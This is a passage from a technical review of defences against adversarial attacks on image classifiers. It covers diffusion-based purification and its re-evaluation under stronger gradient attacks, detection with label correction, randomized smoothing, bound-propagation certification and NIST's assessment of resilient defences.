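The noise has to drown the attacker's change without drowning the object. In the schedule that Lee and Kim (2023) used in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, the full process has 1,000 forward steps, and a purifier stops after a fraction of them. For an attack of 8/255, in units of 1/255 and with pixel values scaled to between −1 and 1 as is usual for diffusion models, this gives:

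| Forward steps | Image multiplied by | Remaining change per value | Typical noise per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.99 | 8 | 14 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 7.6 | 41 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 5 | 99 |

DiffPure uses about 100 steps on CIFAR-10. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise never increases the statistical difference between clean and attacked images, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They also proved an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean original. Part of that limit grows with t\*, which is the reason to stop adding noise early.

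Neither theorem shows that cleaning removes the attack. The limit on the distance includes the full size of the attacker's change, so it doesn't guarantee that cleaning brings the image closer to the original. And the table compares the change with the noise one pixel value at a time, while an attacker coordinates thousands of values. If all 3,072 values move by 8, the change has a length of about 443. After 100 steps its length is about 420, while the noise along that direction is still only 41. The denoiser isn't given this direction, so it will usually remove the change along with the noise. But an attacker who computes gradients through the denoiser can look for a change that the denoiser leaves in.

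Lee and Kim measured the effect of t\* with an attack of this kind. Clean accuracy fell steadily as they added noise, while robust accuracy rose from 44.8% at 100 steps to 50.4% at 200 and then declined. The best noise level depends on the attack and can't be determined from a purifier trained only on clean images, so in practice the defender assumes something about the attacker when choosing t\*.

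### DiffPure's claims and the first re-test

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack and recomputed the images through the whole purifier, a far more rigorous test than most cleaning methods had faced. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), they reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They claimed to beat adversarial training by up to 5.44 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 on ImageNet.

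Lee and Kim suspected the gradients. They repeated the test in several ways, using RobustBench's undefended WideResNet-28-10 as the classifier, so the recovered share is robust accuracy divided by 94.78%:

| Attack on DiffPure | How the attacker got the gradient | Robust accuracy | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD or AutoAttack, whichever did better | BPDA, ignoring the purifier's slope | 81.45% | 85.9% |
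| PGD with EOT | Adjoint method | 74.38% | 78.5% |
| AutoAttack, original paper | Adjoint method | 70.64% | 74.5% |
| AutoAttack | Shortened purifier | 63.60% | 67.1% |
| PGD with EOT | Shortened purifier | 46.84% | 49.4% |

The defence and the budget are the same in every row, but the recovered share falls from 86% to 49%. The lowest figure is slightly above the 46.5% for Mądry and colleagues' network of 2017 and far below the 77.8% for Bartoldson and colleagues' network. (Lee and Kim used 512 test images, which gives a margin of about four points.)

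Other cleaning methods lost even more accuracy. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%, and DISCO, a denoiser that predicts clean pixel colours, fell from 47.18% to zero. Purification also weakened classifiers that were already robust. An adversarially trained network scored 69.03% alone, 58.24% behind a purifier with 100 forward steps, and 52.97% with 200. Nie and colleagues had found that the two defences helped each other, but they had used the weaker gradients in their attacks.

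### Why the first tests misled

Three properties of diffusion purifiers make them hard to attack, and none of them makes the classifier's answer more reliable.

To calculate a gradient directly through the denoising process, a computer has to store the intermediate results of every step. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) puts the memory needed for a 2 GB diffusion model at up to 25 GB after five steps, and DiffPure takes dozens of steps. Nie and colleagues avoided the problem with the adjoint method, which stores almost nothing. It starts from the purified image and solves a second equation backwards through the process, reconstructing each intermediate image.

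In theory this gives the exact gradient, but numerical solvers make small errors that add up. Suppose each forward step reduces a value by 10%, and each backward step approximately undoes this by adding 10%. One step each way leaves 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of the original value, and a hundred steps each way leave only 37%. Because of such errors, the attacker computes gradients at images that the purifier never produced.

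Lee and Kim addressed this problem by shortening the purification process. A diffusion model can remove the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker builds a purifier with, for example, five steps, calculates its gradient directly, and uses the resulting images to attack the full purifier. The gradient is only approximate, but it proved much more useful than the adjoint method's.

DiffPure is also harder to attack because it draws new noise every time. The attacker needs EOT, which takes many passes through an already slow system. Lee and Kim averaged 20 samples at each of 200 attack steps. Randomness probably also explains why AutoAttack was less effective than plain PGD. Auto-PGD compares losses, and with a random defence a high loss may be due to chance.

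BPDA failed because a diffusion model redraws much of the image's detail, so treating the model's slope as 1 is a poor approximation. *DiffAttack* (2023), which proposes an attack on these purifiers, also attributes the failure of earlier attacks to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness.

### Replies and further tests, 2023 to 2026

Lee and Kim also proposed a better purifier. It cleans each image eight times, with little noise in the early rounds and more in the last two, and combines ten of these runs. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy under attack was 55.82%, nine points higher than DiffPure's, while an adversarially trained network of the same architecture had 66.01% under PGD. Each run takes 470 steps, so classifying one image 32 pixels wide requires 4,700 passes through the diffusion network.

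Their test may still have been too weak. *ADBM* (2024) points out that the shortened purifier never supplies the full gradient. Another team had computed the full gradient by storing some intermediate results and recalculating the rest, which saves memory but takes longer. *ADBM* judges both tests insufficient and stresses that testing a random defence requires enough attack steps and random samples.

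*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how much a purifier's measured accuracy depends on the gradient used to attack it. An attack at 8/255 that relied on a U-Net, a common image-processing network, left a diffusion purifier with 69% accuracy because the gradients were useless. The researchers then attacked a weaker purifier, whose nine steps were few enough to compute an exact gradient. Average accuracy fell to 28.1%, and they estimated the worst case at 14.1%. Allowing for images that the system got wrong anyway, the average was 19.9%, only slightly better than a learned image compressor in the same study. The attack took two high-end GPUs two days, which helps explain why so few groups run one.

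Designers of newer purifiers have mostly adopted the stronger tests, though sometimes in weaker form. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) uses PGD with EOT but averages 5 samples, whereas Lee and Kim used 20. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025), whose method retains selected frequencies of the input, uses the shortened-purifier attack. *NADD* (2026) amplifies the noise itself.

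Speed has improved more clearly than robustness. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) trains a model to denoise images almost instantly. The model works with any classifier but doesn't protect them all equally well. Under Diff-PGD, an attack made for diffusion purifiers, a Swin transformer reached 53.9% accuracy, 8.8 points more than with DiffPure, while another transformer, ViT-B/16, reached only 34.1%.

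### Detecting an attack and correcting the label

Cleaning every image damages the images that haven't been attacked. A detector can limit the damage by passing on only suspicious images for correction. Rejecting suspicious images isn't always an option. Morimoto and colleagues give the example of a car that has to stop at a stop sign even when somebody has tampered with the sign.

Their correction method attacks the image a second time:

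1. Take an image that the detector has flagged, together with its present, presumably wrong, label.
2. Compute the gradient that lowers the classifier's confidence in that label.
3. Move the image in that direction until the label changes.
4. Report the new label as the answer.

An attack designed to find the smallest change that causes a misclassification leaves the image just across the boundary from its true class, so the smallest further change that alters the classification usually restores the true class. The method needs no training and doesn't depend on the type of data. On CIFAR-10 it corrected at least 99% of the images from five white-box attacks and 91% from LocalSearch, a black-box attack that alters a few pixels strongly.

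Morimoto and colleagues then combined it with a detector that works on the same principle. It attacks each incoming image and flags those whose labels change too easily. These are the CIFAR-10 results for three versions, averaged over four attacks, with DeepFool as the correcting attack:

| Attack used by the detector | Attacked images detected | Attacked images labelled correctly | Clean images labelled correctly |
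|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA (changes a few pixels) | 95.3% | 90.4% | 85.7% |
| BIM | 94.0% | 89.0% | 86.6% |
| Boundary attack (uses labels only) | 77.5% | 74.5% | 96.4% |

An attacked image that the detector misses keeps its wrong label, so the final accuracy can't exceed the detection rate. In the last row, the detector caught 77.5% of the images and the method corrected 96% of those, which gives the final accuracy of 74.5%. Perfect correction would have added only three points. Against FGSM alone, the same detector caught 52.4% of the images, and accuracy was 42.7%.

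False alarms likewise limit accuracy on clean images. The correction step treats every image it receives as adversarial, so it moves a wrongly flagged clean image out of its correct class. A stricter detector therefore misses fewer adversarial images but causes more clean ones to be misclassified. The JSMA version makes fewer mistakes than the boundary version only if attackers alter more than about 40% of the images.

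All of these adversarial images came from attacks that targeted only the classifier and stopped close to the boundary. The BIM images in the correction test had an average ℓ2 change of 0.27, while a budget of 8/255 allows up to 1.74. An attacker who knew the system could use the rest of the budget to push the image deep into the wrong class. The image would then look normal to the detector, and the correcting attack could not return it to the right class with a small change. The study didn't test this, so its high correction rates apply only to attacks that stop close to the boundary.

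### Advantages against delay and lost detail

Purification is most attractive where retraining is expensive. On ImageNet at 4/255, Lee and Kim compared it with adversarial training for a ResNet-50:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained ResNet-50 tested | 63.86% | 39.11% |
| DiffPure | 71.48% | 38.71% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 70.74% | 42.15% |

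Here purification matched the accuracy of adversarial training under attack, and its accuracy on clean images was seven or eight points higher. The attack on the purifiers ran for 20 steps, a tenth of the number used on CIFAR-10, so their robust accuracy could well be lower under a longer attack.

Cleaning the image also has the advantage of not depending on any particular attack, though this advantage is smaller than it first seemed. Nie and colleagues reported that their method beat adversarial training by up to 36 points on attacks that neither defence had prepared for, but those figures date from before the re-tests. They also concede that their method cannot handle colour-related corruptions, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

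Unlike adversarial training, purification also delays the classification of every image. Nie and colleagues say that DiffPure's running time, which grows in proportion to t\*, makes it too slow for real-time use. The distilled purifier takes 0.1 seconds for an ImageNet picture and 0.5 seconds for a picture of a face 1,024 pixels wide, which may be acceptable for checking uploads.

The loss of detail is harder to avoid, because the purifier cannot separate the detail an attacker adds from the detail in the original photograph. GDMP guides the denoising so that the result stays similar to the input. In Lee and Kim's tests, the strictest guidance raised clean accuracy from 87.70% without guidance to 93.75%, but lowered accuracy under attack from 38.44% to 6.88%. DiffPure, which has no such guidance, lowers the CIFAR-10 classifier's clean accuracy from 94.78% to 90.07%. Its robust accuracy is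 46.84%, so it makes fewer mistakes than the undefended classifier once attackers alter more than about 9% of the images. For Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarially trained network, that threshold is 1.5%.

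## Defences that come with a guarantee

Any tested accuracy can fall when somebody finds a better attack, as DiffPure's did from 81% to 47%. A certified defence instead calculates a distance for each image and proves that no change within that distance can alter the label, even if the change comes from an attack that nobody has invented yet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly with such a proof, or a high-confidence guarantee, for the whole perturbation budget.

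Accuracy under the worst possible attack is at least the certified accuracy and at most the tested accuracy. Certified accuracy can be lower than the true figure because a certification method can fail to find a proof for an image that is safe.

A system in use may receive an image that an attacker has already altered, and it can calculate the distance only around that version. This is still enough to rule out a successful attack if the alteration was smaller than the distance. If the distance is 0.5 and the attacker moved the image by less than 0.5, the original lies inside the protected region, so the classifier gives it the same label. That label may still be wrong, but the attack didn't cause the error.

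### Randomized smoothing

The most widely applicable certificate comes from adding noise and taking a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned an ordinary "base" classifier into a smoothed one as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of each copy.
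2. Label every copy with the base classifier.
3. Return the most common label.
4. If the base classifier gives a noisy copy this label with probability p, and p is above 50%, then no change with an ℓ2 length below R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28. If σ = 0.5 and the base classifier labels 90% of a picture's noisy copies "frog", the picture's certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

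When an attacker shifts the image, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The defender knows 90% of the original cloud was in the classifier's "frog" region, but doesn't know the region's shape, so has to assume the worst one. Cohen and colleagues proved that the worst shape has a flat edge at right angles to the shift. This edge is 0.64 from the centre of the original cloud. After a shift of 0.3, the centre is still 0.34 from the edge, and 75% of the copies remain on the "frog" side. After a shift of 0.64, the centre is on the edge and the vote is tied.

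The formula assumes that all the other votes go to a single rival class. If the defender also knows an upper limit q on the runner-up's probability, the radius is (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which can be larger. The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it works for networks of any size. In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence shown to be feasible on full-size ImageNet pictures.

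An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 covers changing one pixel value by 163 steps out of 255, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by almost 3 steps each. The usual ℓ∞ budget allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. To cover all of these with noise of σ = 0.5, the base classifier would have to give the same label to about 99.97% of the noisy copies.

### Why the guarantee is statistical

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the defender must estimate it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on p. They set the limit so that the chance of certifying too large a radius was at most 0.1% for each image. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies are "frog", the lower limit is about 89.7% and the certified radius is 0.63 instead of 0.64. If only 1,000 copies are used and 900 are "frog", the radius falls to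 about 0.56.

The sample size also limits the radius the method can certify. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the true p could be slightly below 100%, so the largest radius at σ = 0.5 is about 1.9. With 10,000 copies it is 1.6.

Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, so the full test set of 10,000 images would take almost 42 hours. An ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Predicting a label without a radius is much faster. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the system declined to answer for 12% of the images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it declined for 1%. An attacker can make the system decline by pushing the vote close to a tie, even with a change that is within the certified radius.

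The choice of σ affects both accuracy and radius. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. The base classifier also has to recognise noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on them. For each radius, they report the noise level that worked best on ImageNet:

| ℓ2 radius | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
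| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

### Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser

Later researchers put a denoiser in front of the base classifier so that it no longer has to recognise noisy pictures. A diffusion model is well suited to this. The defender picks the point in the diffusion process where the noise matches σ, and the model denoises each copy in a single pass. The proof holds for any base classifier, including one that contains a denoiser, so the vote still gives a certified radius. DiffPure uses the same kind of model but has no certificate.

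Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the single pass misjudges some of the noise, and that the cleaned pictures move further from the originals as σ grows. They therefore fine-tuned the classifier on difficult cases. For each training picture they drew random noise, moved it one step in the direction that raised the classifier's loss, denoised the result, and trained on it. This is similar to FGSM training, except that the attack alters the noise and not the picture. They compared these certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, all with a ResNet-110 as the classifier:

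| Method | ℓ2 0.25 | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ2 0.75 | ℓ2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| SmoothAdv (2019), adversarial training of the smoothed classifier | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier unchanged | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

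(Figures in the same row can come from models with different noise levels.)

The new method leads at the two larger radii, while SmoothAdv leads at 0.25. Their difference at 0.5 is well within the margin of error, which is about four points because Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 500 images.

The adversarially trained ResNet-18 mentioned earlier had a tested accuracy of 61.6% at the same norm and budget (ℓ2, 0.5). Certified accuracy has therefore reached the tested accuracy of a small network from 2019. Adversarial training has improved a great deal since then, so certified accuracy may still be below the tested accuracy of today's best networks.

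On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues report 79% clean accuracy and a certified accuracy of 74% at a radius of 0.5 and 64% at 1.0. Because they used only 100 test images, the 74% has a margin of error of about nine points. That is small enough to establish a gain over the 49% achieved in 2019, but too large to establish the six-point lead over ordinary fine-tuning. These figures can't be compared with the tested ImageNet accuracies at ℓ∞ 4/255, because that limit allows much larger changes. Moving all 150,528 values of an image by 4 steps of 1/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 6.1, while a radius of 0.5 allows every value to move by only a third of a step.

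The denoiser adds computation. On ImageNet, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a 552-million-weight denoiser and a 305-million-weight classifier, and each certificate requires 10,000 noisy copies of the picture. The method chooses the noise level σ separately for each picture, because no single level works well for both small and large radii.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) claims to certify images almost ten times faster by calculating how the noise passes through a linear approximation of the network. It reports 82.0% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 1.0, compared with 59.4% for the best earlier method. At a radius of 3.0, it reports 76.1%. These ℓ1 figures are not comparable with the ℓ2 figures above. A deep network is only roughly linear, so its certificate is as strong as a sampled one only if it also accounts for the approximation error.

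### Following the bounds through a network

Bound propagation gives a proof without sampling. It starts with the range of values that the attacker can give each pixel, and calculates a range for every neuron, layer by layer. The simplest version is interval bound propagation (IBP). *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes each range by a centre μ and a radius r. A layer with weights W and offsets b turns them into

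new centre = Wμ + b, new radius = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.

For example, suppose a neuron has two inputs, 0.6 and 0.4, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.1. Its weights are 2 and −3 and its offset is 0.3. The new centre is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.3, and the new radius is (2 + 3) × 0.1 = 0.5, so the result lies between −0.2 and 0.8. After a ReLU, the range for the next layer is 0 to 0.8.

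At the last layer, the method calculates the smallest possible lead of the correct class over each other class. If all these leads are positive, no attack within the budget can change the label. The calculation is quick, but the ranges are often much too wide. For example, if a later neuron subtracts one copy of the example neuron's output from another, the true result is always 0, but IBP treats the two copies as independent and gives a range from −0.8 to 0.8. Such errors build up from layer to layer.

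Tighter methods track a pair of linear bounds for each neuron instead of a plain range. An exact method can also split the problem at each ReLU whose input might be positive or negative and solve the two cases separately. The number of cases can double with every split, so the running time can grow exponentially with network size.

### Training a network that allows a proof

Robustness proofs usually fail on networks with ordinary or adversarial training. Certified training therefore uses the bounds to calculate an upper limit on the worst-case loss and minimises that limit, so the network learns weights that keep the ranges narrow. IBP's loose bounds have worked better for this than tighter ones, apparently because they change more smoothly as the weights change.

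The five-layer network in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table used a method of this kind, CROWN-IBP. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, combined the bounds with PGD examples and also trained the network to imitate the internal signals of an adversarially trained "teacher" of the same architecture. All of these networks faced the same norm and budget, ℓ∞ 8/255:

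| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP (2020) | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |
| De Palma's network (average of six runs) | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| De Palma's teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% (500 images) |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | None reported |

For the CROWN-IBP network, the two limits are only 0.40 percentage points apart. AutoAttack left 3,264 of the 10,000 images correctly labelled, and the proof covers 3,224 of them, so a future attack can fool at most 40 more. The teacher's certified accuracy is zero because the verification program found no proofs, although De Palma allowed it up to ten minutes per image. Its true accuracy under attack could therefore be anywhere from near zero to 41.62%.

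Measured against RobustBench's undefended model, CROWN-IBP is guaranteed to recover 34.0% of the accuracy lost to attack and De Palma's network 37.0%, while the network from Bartoldson and colleagues recovered 77.8% in tests. Much of this gap is due to differences in network size and training images. It is fairer to compare De Palma's network with its teacher. In the run that De Palma compared directly, certified training lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by only 5 points but clean accuracy by 23. As a result, De Palma's network makes fewer mistakes than the undefended one only if attackers alter more than about half of the images.

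The cost is much lower at smaller budgets. At 2/255, De Palma's method gives 81.59% clean accuracy, 70.62% under AutoAttack and 64.43% certified.

### Networks with a built-in speed limit

Another way to get a certificate is to build a Lipschitz network, in which no class score can move by more than the ℓ2 length of the change to the image. A change of length 0.5 can then lower the correct class's score by at most 0.5 and raise a rival's by at most 0.5, so a lead above 1 is safe against changes of that size. Checking the lead takes a single pass through the network. De Palma notes that the ℓ∞ version also does better than ordinary ReLU networks at 8/255.

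*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports that the best certified accuracy of Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 is 78.1% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.141 (36/255). This budget is less than a third of the 0.5 used for smoothing, so the 78.1% doesn't show that Lipschitz networks are better. Most certificates also leave open the risk of a mistake in the program that calculates them. The paper proves its own program correct, but its CIFAR-10 network is about 30 points less accurate than the best.

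Lipschitz networks had long been weak on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales them to billions of weights and reports certified accuracy 8% higher than earlier work at an ℓ2 budget of 1 and 3% higher at 36/255.

### The defences that NIST considers resilient

The 2025 edition of AI 100-2, NIST's reference report on attacks against machine learning, lists three classes of defence that "have proven to be resilient" against altered inputs, and gives limits for each:

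| Defence | Limits according to NIST |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Usually lowers clean accuracy, and generating the attacks makes training expensive |
| Randomized smoothing | Lowers accuracy, and usually certifies only some of the test images |
| Formal verification, including bound propagation | Scales poorly, takes a lot of computation, and supports only some mathematical operations |

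Purification appears only as part of smoothing, where a diffusion denoiser runs before the vote. NIST doesn't consider detection an easier alternative, citing work which found that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as defending against them. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* reports NIST's view that the very high cost of formal verification has prevented its wide adoption.

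NIST also calls the conflict between robustness and accuracy "inherent", which is a stronger claim than the evidence for image classifiers supports, given the distances Yang and colleagues measured between classes.

NIST published a draft successor, SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) builds on the AI 100-2 series and still includes evasion among its keywords, but NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on "Agentic SI Systems" (SI stands for super intelligence) and their mitigations. The announcement doesn't mention image classifiers or any change in the assessment of their defences. The draft is open for comment until 18 December 2026, so the 2025 list remains NIST's latest final assessment.
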